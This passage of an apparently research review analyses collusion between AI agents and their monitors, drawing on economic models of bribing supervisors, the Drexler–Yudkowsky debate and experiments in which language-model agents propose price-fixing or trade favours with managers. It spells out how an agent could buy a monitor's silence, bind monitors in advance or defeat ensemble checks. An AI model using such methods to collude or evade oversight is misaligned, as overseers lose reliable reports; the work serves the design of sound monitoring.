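An equilibrium theorem doesn't guarantee that learning agents will find a good contract. Contracts that transfer reward pose the same difficulty as fines do in the Gifting game. An agent can't tell whether a contract is worth signing until it has learned how to act under it, and it gets little practice under contracts it doesn't sign.

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, addresses this with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). The method borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a single agent learns to pursue whichever of many goals it is given. Each contract changes the agents' rewards, so it acts as a different goal. MOCA first trains the agents to play under randomly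 drawn contracts. The agents learn which contracts to propose and accept only after they have learned how much reward to expect under each one.

Haupt and colleagues tested the method on single-move games and on longer simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource. Contracts helped the agents overcome the conflict between their own rewards and the group's. All the agents whose rewards counted could take part in the contract, as the theorem assumes, so the tests provide no evidence about the effects on a driver or a downstream town outside the agreement.

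The journal version also proves that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents have only partial information. A larger set allows better agreements but takes longer to explore, so the designer faces a trade-off. If there is an outsider, the designer has another reason to keep the set small, because the extra welfare goes to the signers and some of the additional contracts may produce it by making the outsider worse off.

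### Experiments with larger groups and language models

Contracts also disadvantage non-signers in Diplomacy, a seven-player war game far more complicated than Gifting. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let some agents agree on their next moves. The remaining agents had the same strategy but couldn't negotiate. Agents that could commit to exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't negotiate. With simpler contracts, in which two players only promised not to attack each other, negotiators won at most 56% more often.

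Each negotiator's advantage grew with the number of negotiators. If the figure of 2.49 comes from games with six negotiators and the win rates add up to 1, the agent left out won about 6% of the time, compared with 14% if all seven agents had been equal. As in Gifting, the contracts fixed actions and involved no payments. The agents had stopped learning before the tests began and found good deals by simulating how the game might continue, so the experiment measures the effect of being able to make contracts, not whether agents learn to exclude others.

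Kramár and colleagues then removed enforcement. Agents that broke their agreements when it suited them won almost three times as often as agents that always kept them. When most other agents retaliated against anyone who broke an agreement, an agent did best by breaking very few. Retaliation can therefore hold an alliance together without outside authority, although it puts the agents who carry it out at a disadvantage and didn't entirely remove the advantage of cheating. Agents may enforce harmful contracts on their own even if a designer refuses to enforce them.

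Experiments with language models have added payments but have not included a third party outside the contract. Tewolde and colleagues had each model propose a contract with payments that depended on the players' actions, and the group then voted on which one to use. On a scale where 0 is what the players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates, the average rose from 0.07 without contracts to 0.80 with them. Some models gained far more than others. GPT-4o averaged 0.45, while a version of Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning averaged 1.14. The amount above 1 must have come from other players, through payments or exploitation. Even GPT-4o did better than it had without contracts, so being a party to the agreement offered some protection.

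Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language models cross a board of red and blue squares. Each player uses up a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters, and scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip it has left. On some boards the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs one of red's chips. Giving that chip away would lower red's score from 70 to 65 and raise blue's from 0 to 75. A contract in which blue promises red, say, 10 points for reaching the goal can make both better off, provided red also gives up the chip. In this game, where a trade affects only the two players making it, Wyse and colleagues found that contracts the models negotiated themselves could improve on ordinary trading.

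Simpler learners can also learn to pay for help. In *History Matters* (2026), two independent Q-learners took turns deciding whether to accept a small loss to give the other a large benefit. When they could not transfer money, neither ever helped. When they could, and each started with one unit, after 5,000 training episodes the agent whose turn it was had learned to help and the other had learned to pay it one unit. The game had only these two agents, so the trade could not harm a third party.

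*Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) does include an opponent who is not part of the transfer. Two players compete separately against a common adversary for a set of prizes, and one can donate part of its budget to the other or leave some of the prizes to it. If both players gain from such a transfer, they gain at the adversary's expense. But the paper is a mathematical analysis of rational players, who transfer the means to compete instead of transferring reward.

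A non-exhaustive search found no experiments from 2024 to 2026 in which deep reinforcement learning agents learned to bribe one another at a non-signer's expense. The closest results are the auction simulations of Kolumbus and colleagues, where the seller loses revenue but the experimenters chose the payments. Researchers could test for learned bribery in the existing Gifting game by replacing contracts over actions with contracts that transfer reward and leaving one player unable to sign. The agents would need the kind of practice that forced signing or MOCA provides, because otherwise agents that never bribed anyone might simply have failed to learn how contracts work.

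## Paying a monitor to stay silent

A designer who can't watch every agent can appoint another agent to do it. The monitor then learns things that the monitored agent may want to hide, and the monitored agent can use a side payment to keep the monitor silent. Economists have studied this problem in human organizations since the 1980s. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes organizations with three levels, in which a principal (the designer) hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor (the monitor) to watch the agent and report back. One of its examples is a restaurant, where the maître d' oversees the waiters for the owner.

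### The engineer and the worker

In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The factory owner sees only that the parts arrived. A production engineer takes a sample, counts the faults and reports a number. The engineer can leave faults out but can't invent them, because the worker could challenge an inflated count.

Suppose first that the owner can see and control any payment between the engineer and the worker. A flat wage is then enough to get honest reports from the engineer, who earns the same however many faults are reported. The owner can use the reports to set the worker's pay, for example at 100 minus 10 per reported fault, which gives the worker a reason to be careful. If the engineer's wage is 50 and the engineer finds and reports five faults, the worker also earns 50.

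If they can pay each other in secret, the worker can offer the engineer 20 for a report of no faults. That report would bring the worker another 50 and cost the engineer nothing, so the worker would gain 30 and the engineer 20.

The owner could respond by paying the engineer a bounty of 10 for each reported fault. The pair's total pay is then 150 whatever the engineer reports, so they gain nothing by hiding faults. But before the work starts, the engineer can still agree to pass every bounty on to the worker. The worker then gets 100 however many faults there are and stops taking care, and the two can share the benefit of the saved effort. A bigger bounty makes this worse, because faults would then raise the pair's total pay. Tirole proves that in this example no payment based on the engineer's reports can get more than the minimum effort out of the worker, so the owner is better off without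 an engineer.

The result is this extreme because the owner learns about quality only from the engineer. If customers return faulty parts, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to the returns, which gives the engineer a reason to keep the worker careful. In the limiting case, the engineer pays the owner a fixed sum and keeps everything the workshop earns, so hiding faults would only cost the engineer money. This solves the problem only if the workshop's results show up as money that everyone can observe and the engineer is risk-neutral, which means caring about average earnings and not about how much they vary. Tirole thinks most human supervisors are too averse to risk. The arrangement also protects only the owner, because an engineer who bears the workshop's full result has no more reason than the owner had to report faults that harm someone else.

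Hidden transfers between people are rarely money, because money leaves evidence. Tirole mentions workers who spare their foreman strikes and complaints, and defence contractors who hire civil servants they have dealt with. Even when a favour is visible, it can be hard to act on, since the contractor can say it hired the official for his talent. No court enforces these bargains, so most depend on the two sides dealing with each other repeatedly. Tirole supports this account with case studies and what he calls casual observation, which show that such bargains exist but not how common they are.

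### The price of silence

A favour usually costs the giver more than it is worth to the receiver. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, include this loss in a model of a regulated company. The company's costs may be high or low, and the US Congress, which sets the terms, can't tell which. A regulatory agency sometimes finds out. A low-cost company earns extra profit if the agency keeps quiet, so it may try to bribe the agency. Giving the agency a benefit worth $1 costs the company $(1 + λ), because bribes carry legal risks and officials would rather have cash than entertainment. Congress can prevent a deal if

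$$(1 + \lambda)(s_1 - s_0) \ge \Phi,$$

where $s_1$ is the agency's pay if it reports that costs are low, $s_0$ is its pay if it reports nothing, and $\Phi$ is the extra profit that the company would lose.

The same condition applies to any monitor that has found evidence. Let *S* be what a report would cost the monitored agent, *r* the extra reward the monitor gets for reporting, and *k* the transfer efficiency, which here equals 1/(1 + λ). The agent will give up at most *S* for silence, and that is worth *kS* to the monitor. By staying silent, the monitor loses *r*. The agent can therefore buy silence when *kS* > *r*, and the reward scheme is collusion-proof when

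$$r \ge kS.$$

The table gives illustrative values of *k*.

| How the agent can pay | *k* | Reward needed if a report costs the agent 100 | Largest cost to the agent at which a reward of 20 still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours | 0.2 | 20 | 100 |
| Money, with half lost in hiding it | 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| Money, with nothing lost | 1 | 100 | 20 |

A designer who gives agents a good way to pay each other must either raise the reward fivefold or accept that the monitor will protect only against small offences.

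The same holds when agents check each other. Suppose two agents each have evidence against the other. An agent that reports gains 20, and the agent it accuses loses 100.

| | Second agent stays silent | Second agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| First agent stays silent | 0, 0 | −100, 20 |
| First agent reports | 20, −100 | −80, −80 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the designer relies on it to make no-regret learners report. If each agent's user promises the other agent 21 for staying silent, both agents learn to stay silent and the payments cancel out, as with the two sellers who promised to pay each other for high prices. Neither user wants to withdraw the promise, because they would save 21 but lose 100. To stop this, the designer has to raise the reward to 100.

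The extra cost to the designer depends on how often the monitor has something to report. If it finds evidence in a tenth of all rounds, raising the reward from 20 to 100 raises the average cost from 2 to 10 per round. But if agents choose whether to misbehave, a reliable monitor may deter them, and the designer then seldom pays the reward. Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) proves that when the monitor checks effort and its evidence can't be faked, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra. Payment channels are therefore most expensive for the designer where even honest agents make mistakes, as when a careful worker still produces some faulty parts.

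### Lowering the stakes

The designer can also lower *S* instead of raising *r*. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress weakens the company's incentive to cut costs, which shrinks the extra profit that a low-cost company could earn if the agency stayed silent. No bribes are paid, but the possibility of bribery still makes the regulation less efficient, and the low-cost company ends up with less profit than if it could not bribe anyone. The factory owner could likewise deduct 5 per fault instead of 10. Hiding five faults would then be worth 25 to the worker instead of 50, and half the bounty would keep the engineer honest after the faults were found. But the worker would also have half as much incentive to avoid faults.

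Outsiders harmed by the monitor's silence might add to the monitor's reward, but others prefer silence. In this model, the company produces less when Congress lacks information about costs. People who live near a polluting plant benefit from the lower output, so they too may pay the agency to withhold evidence. The plant's customers want more output, so they have no reason to pay for silence.

The condition *r* ≥ *kS* also assumes that both sides know what they are bargaining over. Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020) prove in *Sweet Lemons* that a designer can break up collusion by giving one side information that the other lacks. In their model, the designer then gets the monitor's information without paying extra for it. So *kS* is the smallest reward that keeps the monitor honest under a simple reward for reporting, and a more sophisticated scheme may cost less.

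### Rewards that invite false accusations

A large reward for reporting also gives the monitor a reason to accuse innocent agents. *Allowing the lesser of two evils* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2006) compares two traffic stops. A police officer needs a blood test to convict a drunk driver, so a reward for convictions makes bribes less tempting and does little harm to sober drivers. But the officer's word may be enough to convict someone of running a red light, and then the same reward tempts the officer to stop drivers who did nothing wrong.

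Suppose a monitor can invent evidence, a report costs the accused agent 100, and money can be transferred without loss. If the monitor receives a reward of 20 for a report, it can threaten an innocent agent with a false one and demand anything between 20 and 100. If the designer raises the reward to 100 to stop guilty agents from buying silence, an innocent agent can no longer offer enough to buy it either, and the monitor does best by filing the false report.

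The designer can check some reports and punish the monitor for false ones. If a check exposes a false report with probability *d* and the monitor then pays a penalty *F* instead of receiving the reward, lying doesn't pay as long as

$$dF \ge (1 - d)\,r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d \ge \frac{r}{r + F}.$$

With a penalty of 100, the designer must expose one false report in six when the reward is 20, and one in two when the reward is 100. A payment channel between the agents therefore also means the designer must do more to check the monitor.

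This problem does not arise if the monitor can hide evidence but not invent it, unless the monitor and the agent can forge evidence together. In *Bribery vs. extortion* (2008), the same three economists give the example of a driver who helps an officer swap a blood sample for a clean one. Suppose the designer pays an agent 100 for proof that it worked and nothing without proof. If the monitor has found nothing either way, the agent will offer the monitor a share of the 100 to help fake the proof. The designer could prevent this by paying the monitor 100 for honestly reporting that it found nothing. But a monitor that has found real proof could then earn 100 by suppressing it, so it could threaten to do that to extort money from an agent that did its job.

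Khalil and colleagues conclude that the designer should always prevent extortion but may do better to allow some bribery. If the designer pays the monitor nothing for an empty report, an agent without proof will bribe the monitor to fake some. If they split the reward of 100 equally, that agent keeps 50, while an agent with real proof keeps all 100. Working still pays better than shirking, so the bribe acts as a partial penalty. Extortion has the opposite effect because it takes money from agents that did work. This argument assumes that reports are used only to set pay. If customers rely on a report to learn whether a product is safe, a forged report can harm them directly.

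An agent facing extortion could also report the monitor. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* shows how a principal can use whistle-blowing to deter secret deals and blackmail by the monitor.

The monitor could also threaten to hide evidence unless the outsiders its report would protect pay up. Laffont and Tirole point out that this threat isn't credible in a single encounter, because the monitor would lose its reward by carrying it out. A larger reward makes the threat even less credible. A monitor that deals with many agents might still carry it out once or twice to build a reputation.

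### Paying the monitor not to look

The agent can pay the monitor before it looks for evidence, rather than after it finds something, as in the cases so far. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds these advance payments and a cost of monitoring to Tirole's model. It finds that the principal can ignore advance payments if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise, the principal has to widen the gap between the monitor's pay for a report with evidence and its pay for a report without any.

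A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a check costs the monitor *c* and turns up evidence with probability *q*. A monitor that checks and reports expects to earn *qr* − *c*. The agent expects a check to cost it *qS*, so it can offer the monitor a benefit of up to *kqS* for not looking. The monitor refuses only if *qr* − *c* is at least that much, which means

$$r \ge kS + \frac{c}{q}.$$

If a check costs 5 and finds evidence a quarter of the time, the last term is 20. This raises the necessary reward from 100 to 120 if agents can pay money, and from 20 to 40 if they can only do favours.

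These deals are also harder to detect. The monitor truthfully reports that it found nothing, so an auditor who compared the monitor's reports with its evidence would find no contradiction. The auditor would have to check how hard the monitor had looked.

The agent and the monitor can even make the deal before the agent has done anything wrong. Suppose the monitor earns 100 for reporting misbehavior, the agent loses 100 if reported, and the agent could gain 10 by misbehaving. If the monitor is free to report, the agent behaves, and the monitor never earns the reward. But the agent can pay the monitor 1 to sign a binding contract to stay silent and then misbehave, which leaves the agent with 9 and the monitor with 1. A bigger reward wouldn't prevent this, because without the contract the monitor wouldn't earn it. The engineer and the worker defeat the owner's bounty in much the same way. The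 condition *r* ≥ *kS* therefore protects the designer only if the monitor can't bind itself in advance to stay silent.

### Which assumptions carry over to AI agents

The economic analysis assumes that the monitor values what the agent can give it. Whether a monitor trained by reinforcement learning does so depends on how the designer calculates its reward. If transfers from other agents count towards the reward, as they do in the gifting experiments and the payment-policy model, *k* is 1 unless the designer makes transfers lose value. If the reward depends only on the monitor's reports, transfers are worth nothing to the monitor and *k* is zero.

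A language model working as a monitor may have no use for money, and only tests can show whether it responds to an offer anyway. But the company that runs the monitor does have a use for money, and if another company runs the monitored agent, that company can pay it to configure the monitor to overlook things. The relevant *k* is then that of the monitor's owner, and it may be close to 1.

Someone also has to enforce the deal. If the agent promises to pay after the monitor has kept quiet, it has no reason in a single encounter to keep the promise. If it pays first, the monitor can take the money and report anyway. In human organizations the main solution is repetition, and we can work out how far that goes. Suppose the agent has something to hide in every round, and that each round counts for $\delta$ times as much as the one before. The agent pays *b* after each silent round, and the monitor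 reports it forever if it once fails to pay. By not paying, the agent saves *b* now but loses *S* − *b* in every later round. It keeps its promise if

$$b \le \frac{\delta}{1 - \delta}\,(S - b), \qquad \text{or} \qquad b \le \delta S.$$

The agent can credibly promise at most $\delta S$, so the monitor needs a reward of only $k\delta S$. With $S$ = 100, $k$ = 1 and $\delta$ = 0.5, the reward is 50. If software can hold the agent's money and release it automatically after a round in which the monitor stays silent, the agent can promise the full 100, and the necessary reward doubles to 100. So adding a way to enforce promises weakens monitoring even if agents could already pay each other.

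A company usually rewards a monitor with money, so a fivefold increase comes out of its budget. In training, the reward is a number, and the designer can change it from 20 to 100 at no expense. The main drawback is then false accusations, since a monitor trained with the larger reward has more to gain from reporting things that didn't happen. Once training ends and the monitor no longer learns, changing the number has no effect on it. Its response to an offer then depends on what it has already learned.

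A designer can also reward a monitor that reports well by continuing to use it, and replace one that doesn't. This reward probably matters more to the company selling the monitor than to the monitor itself. Its size is also hard to adjust, because the designer either keeps the monitor or drops it.

Penalties of this kind can even make bribery useful to the designer. Bac and Bag (2005), in *Beneficial Collusion in Corruption Control*, study an official who sells licences to unqualified applicants and a supervisor who may catch the official. Penalties such as dismissal bring the government no money, whereas the official can pay the supervisor in cash. They find that the government may do better to let the supervisor take bribes than to pay for honest reports. The prospect of a bribe gives the supervisor a reason to investigate, and paying it makes corruption less profitable for the official.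 Retraining or shutting down an AI agent likewise brings the designer no money. A bribe can replace the punishment that would follow a report, but if the designer needs the report to repair a dangerous fault, the monitor's silence leaves the fault in place.

AI monitors may be easier to keep honest than human ones in one respect. Tirole's exception requires a monitor that doesn't mind risk, and standard reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize their average reward, however much it varies. A designer could therefore base an AI monitor's whole reward on how the monitored work turns out, which few human employees would accept. This works only if a side payment can't make up for a bad result and the result arrives while the monitor is still learning. The result may arrive too late if, for example, a program has a hidden flaw that causes no trouble for years.

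## Whether more monitors make silence too expensive to buy

With a single monitor, the designer needs a reward of at least *kS* to prevent bribery, and large rewards invite false accusations. Several monitors can make the reward smaller. Suppose *n* monitors each hold evidence against an agent, any one of them can expose it, and each earns *r* for doing so. The agent has to make silence worth at least *r* to every monitor. Since only a fraction *k* of what it gives up reaches them, silence costs at least

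$$\frac{nr}{k}.$$

If five monitors would each receive a reward of 30 for reporting, buying their silence costs 150, even if nothing is lost in the transfers. An agent that would lose 100 from a report would lose more by paying them.

With five monitors, a reward of 20 each is enough to match a stake of 100. If all five report, the designer still pays 100 in total, but each monitor has less to gain by lying, so the designer can deter false reports by exposing a smaller share of them.

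### When silence costs less

The price of silence depends on how many monitors find the evidence, not on how many the designer employs. Suppose each of five monitors independently has a one-in-four chance of finding it, and an agent with 100 at stake can afford to pay at most three of them to keep quiet. At least one monitor finds the evidence 76% of the time, but the designer learns the truth only if four or five do, which happens 1.6% of the time. If all five read the same log, they find the evidence together or not at all, and the designer learns the truth 25% of the time. It works better still if the monitors search separately and share their findings automatically. The agent then has to pay all five whenever one succeeds, which it can't afford, so the designer learns the truth 76% of the time. The sharing has to be automatic because the agent could otherwise pay the finder to keep quiet.

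Monitors that are copies of one model add less protection than monitors with unrelated flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flaw in a monitor's training makes it ignore evidence. The chance that five monitors all ignore it is 1 in 100,000 if their flaws are unrelated, but 1 in 10 if they are copies, because copies share the same flaw.

A single payment may also be enough to keep every monitor silent. The agent might free up computing time that all of them use, and threaten to take it back if any of them reports. If this costs the agent 40 and is worth 40 to each monitor, it beats a reward of 30 for reporting, whether there are five monitors or fifty.

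Splitting one reward among the monitors that report saves the designer money, but it can also make silence cheaper to buy. Suppose the total reward is 30. If all five monitors report, each gets 6. A monitor that reports alone gets the full 30, so an agent that makes each monitor a separate promise still has to pay each one 30, or 150 in total. But the agent can offer a binding contract that pays each monitor slightly more than 6 for silence and takes effect only if all five sign. If any monitor refuses, they all report and get 6 each, so each is better off signing, and silence costs the agent just over 30 in total. Monitors that are copies of one another might stay silent for the same payment without the contract, if each expects the others to do whatever it does.

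Designers may not want to let a single monitor convict an agent, because monitors make mistakes. If each of five monitors wrongly accuses an honest agent 5% of the time, at least one does so in 23% of cases, but a majority does so in only about 0.1%. Under majority rule, however, a guilty agent needs to silence only three monitors, which costs 90 at 30 each, an amount it can afford.

Majority rule is weaker still if the designer rewards only reports that the majority upholds. A lone report then earns nothing, so silence by all five monitors is an equilibrium, and under Monderer and Tennenholtz's price formula the cost of an equilibrium is zero. The agent can promise each monitor 31 for staying silent if at least two others report, and 0.01 for staying silent otherwise. Silence is then every monitor's best choice whatever the others do, and once all five have learned this, the agent pays 0.05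 in total. A designer can avoid this by inspecting more closely after any single report and paying for the report if the inspection confirms it.

If monitors' votes have different weights, the agent also has to work out whom to pay. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra) shows that this problem is NP-complete in some settings, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in a small group, because an agent facing five monitors can check all 32 combinations.

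Adding monitors helps least when monitors can commit to staying silent before the agent misbehaves. In the earlier example, an agent that could gain 10 by misbehaving paid one monitor 1 to sign away its right to report. The agent could pay five monitors 1 each and still keep 5.

### Drexler's argument

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that designers can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. He considers systems that answer questions and might answer deceptively to further their own aims. A designer who can't trust any one system could have several propose answers and others criticize them. The usual objection is that proposers and critics would collude. Drexler replies that a single critic could disrupt the collusion, and that designers can choose conditions that make collusion harder in the first place. He claims only that suitable groups of systems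 are practical to build, which leaves open that other groups would be unsafe.

Drexler restated the argument in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adding limits on communication to the original conditions. A way to pay or to make binding commitments weakens each condition:

| Condition | Why it hinders collusion | Effect of payments or commitments | Support for the condition |
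|---|---|---|---|
| Many systems | More parties have to agree | The total price rises, unless one payment satisfies all | Experiments with sellers |
| One defector can expose the rest | Every party has to be satisfied | The others can pay a reluctant party or fine it for reporting | Theory |
| Different models and histories | Parties are less likely to settle on the same plan | Payments can compensate whoever the plan favours least | Mixed experiments with sellers |
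| Opposed aims | One party's gain is another's loss | Payments can make up the loss if the total gain is positive | Theory |
| Single decisions without memory | Nobody can retaliate later | Software can hold the money and release it at once | Theory |
| Limited communication | Parties can't agree on a plan | The size of a payment can carry a message | Experiments with a card game |
| Little shared knowledge | Parties can't predict each other | A contract that all can read tells them what to expect | An experiment with sellers |

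None of the experiments let the agents pay each other. In the card game Liar's Bar, two players did much better when they had a secret message channel. In the pricing experiments, language models acted as sellers and set prices without communicating. The sellers aren't monitors, but a seller that undercuts a cartel can spoil it much as an honest monitor can.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two identical sellers settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. That figure rose to 36% with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Adding sellers therefore broke up collusion only once there were more than three.

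The effect of diversity depended on how the sellers differed. Keppo and colleagues found that the price increase fell from 22% to 10% when one seller was patient and the other short-sighted, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices. It fell to between 2% and 8% when a language model faced a Q-learning agent. But a larger and a smaller language model still raised prices by 21%, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

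Buying models from different companies may not help much either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers and models from four providers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek, while GPT sellers captured none because they priced above the monopoly level. Mixed markets were on average no less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the single-model average.

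In these mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. A side payment could compensate the price leader for lost sales, and so might make a diverse group more stable. Lee did not test payments, so this is an inference from the economics.

The case for opposed aims and single decisions is theoretical. Paul Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) describes two agents that can each steal a cookie worth 1. If the other agent interferes, it gets 1 and the thief loses 2. In a single encounter, each would stop the other, so neither steals. But both steal if they meet every day or can each commit to interfering only if the other does.

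Christiano still doubts that training would produce this kind of collusion by default. Stochastic gradient descent, which trains most neural networks through many small corrections, is a no-regret learner under simplifying assumptions. An agent trained this way would learn to interfere with a thief, because interfering would have earned it more each time. Payments remove that protection, as they did with the two sellers in the cartel example. If each agent's owner promises the other agent 1.1 for not interfering, both agents learn to steal.

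Rewards for exposing others have a similar weakness. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that robots and other embodied agents put down an honesty deposit and earn a reward for reporting collusion. It proves that with a large enough deposit, each agent does better by reporting than by colluding. The scheme also keeps informers anonymous so that the others can't punish them. But colluders with a commitment channel could put down deposits of their own in a contract that destroys all the money if anyone reports. An informer would then lose that second deposit even if nobody knew who it was. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that AI collusion is often tacit or covert, so deterrence depends on detecting it rather than on confessions. When collusion is paid, though, an informer has an offer or a transfer to report.

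General results are still missing. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interactions between AI systems, wants researchers to study how similarity, communication and the number of agents affect collusion.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. In a world with 20 superintelligences and humanity, he argues, the 20 would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. People couldn't join because they can't reliably tell from such a system's code how it will act.

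The main example is a bribe to a monitor. One system, whose hidden goal is to make staples, proposes designs for molecular machines. Another, whose hidden goal is to make paperclips, checks them. The proposer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. It doesn't need to know the checker's goal, because a share of the universe is useful for almost any goal. The checker only has to verify the commitment. In a second version, the design works like an automated escrow because it contains code, which the checker can read, for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two systems.

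This lets the proposer offer far more than 100, although the price of silence, *nr*/*k*, still rises with the number of monitors. If it split the universe equally with 99 monitors, each would get 1%, which is more than any designer could offer as a reward. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the related point in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* that rewards for informers work only until the systems can seize the rewards for themselves.

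Much depends on whether the systems can trust each other's promises. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same supplement, suggests that they might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to verify, or jointly build a third system that both trust. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they could make deals without communicating, because sufficiently capable systems would all arrive at the same best methods of reasoning, and each could predict the others by consulting its own. If that is right, limiting communication would not be enough to prevent collusion, and training the systems differently would help less as they became more capable.

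Drexler anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a system able to infer that others like it exist could also infer that it faces specialized critics and judges unlike itself, and would see that deception was risky. Reading another system's code also requires access to it, which a designer can refuse and a competing company has good reason to refuse.

Both sides are arguing about systems that nobody has tested. The supplement cites evidence that current models can send each other secret messages even if they were trained separately, which is a problem for any design that relies on limiting communication. In an exploratory comparison by Nakamura and colleagues of models that had a secret channel but no instruction to collude, larger models tended to take fewer collusive actions than smaller ones. This runs against Yudkowsky's expectation that collusion increases with capability, but it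 is weak evidence about systems capable enough to verify each other's commitments.

### Pairs and large ensembles

An intermediate view is that Drexler's argument holds for large, carefully designed ensembles, but Yudkowsky is right about unconstrained two-player arrangements. The usual example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges. On this view, the probability that the debaters collude approaches 1 as they become more capable.

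If one debater wins exactly what the other loses, no transfer of reward can make both better off. But Christiano points out that the debaters' aims would be only nearly opposed, since both might gain by changing the setup, for example by getting control of how the judge's scores are recorded. They could then share the gain, and each would need the agreement of only one other system.

Buying an ensemble's silence requires every checker to accept the offer. If each checker accepts with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, all 20 checkers in a group accept only 12% of the time. If greater capability raises each checker's probability to 0.999, all 20 accept 98% of the time, and the group offers little more protection than a single checker. The extra protection also disappears if the checkers are so alike that they all accept or refuse together. The intermediate view therefore needs some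 checkers to keep refusing, for reasons of their own, as systems improve. A reliable way to verify promises makes that less likely, because it removes one reason to refuse from every checker at once.

Some tasks can be checked without an agent that could accept a side payment. For example, a simple program can check a formal proof, however clever the system that found it, and nobody can bribe the program because it doesn't act for reward.

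## What experiments show about AI agents that check each other

A non-exhaustive search found no experiments testing whether one language-model agent can pay another not to report its behavior. In most studies of agents that check each other, the agents have no way to pay, so these studies show collusion without side payments. They measure how often agents stop checking without being paid to, but not how much an agent would have to pay for a monitor's silence.

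### Agents that can pay or trade favours

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that can send each other money, though none of them is a monitor. In a typical run, four language models each operate a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They compete for the same customers, email each other, and can also transfer products. They are instructed to make a profit, with no mention of deception or collusion.

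Over 20 simulated years, 13 models sent 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of these as misaligned, using a language model as judge and a program that compared factual claims with the simulation's records. About two thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims. About a fifth, or roughly 70 emails, proposed or hinted at collusion, which is less than 3% of all emails sent. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 asked Gemini 3 Pro to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. The classification depended on what an email proposed, so it doesn't show whether prices rose afterwards.

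The agents kept 57% of the transfer promises they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32% in neutral ones. If a monitor knew that an agent kept 57% of its promises, and cared only about its average reward, it would value a promise of 100 at 57. But most of the misaligned emails contained false claims rather than offers to collude, so the rate for bribes could be quite different. The agents also made 137 false claims about payments, all of which the senders could have checked in their own bank records, so a monitor that took bribes to stay silent would have to check that the money had arrived.

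*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent, the manager, the power to monitor the others. In each round, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. Each token returns only 0.32 to the agent that contributed it, so the game is a social dilemma. The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards, and each token spent changes another agent's payoff by 3. Monitoring had a large effect on some models. Grok 3, for example, contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in every case with one.

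Every five rounds the agents elect a manager, and candidates can make private offers to voters. When the job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen offered deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round). When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens per round, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also began to offer deals, while GPT-4o, the sixth model, still offered none.

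The future monitor makes these offers to the agents it will monitor, which is the reverse of a bribe for silence. The effect on monitoring could be similar, because a manager that owes its job to a worker's vote has a reason to go easy on that worker. The manager can also repay the worker easily, since each token it spends on a reward gives the worker 3. The manager's salary was the same whatever it did, so the experiment doesn't show that paying a monitor for its reports is a mistake.

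### Two agents that approve each other's work

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, studied pairs of agents that verify each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents complete a task, such as finding out whether a piece of code has a bug. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Afterwards, each agent learns whether its verdict was right and writes a private note that it can read in later episodes. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used the same setup and analysed the transcripts that Shi and colleagues released.

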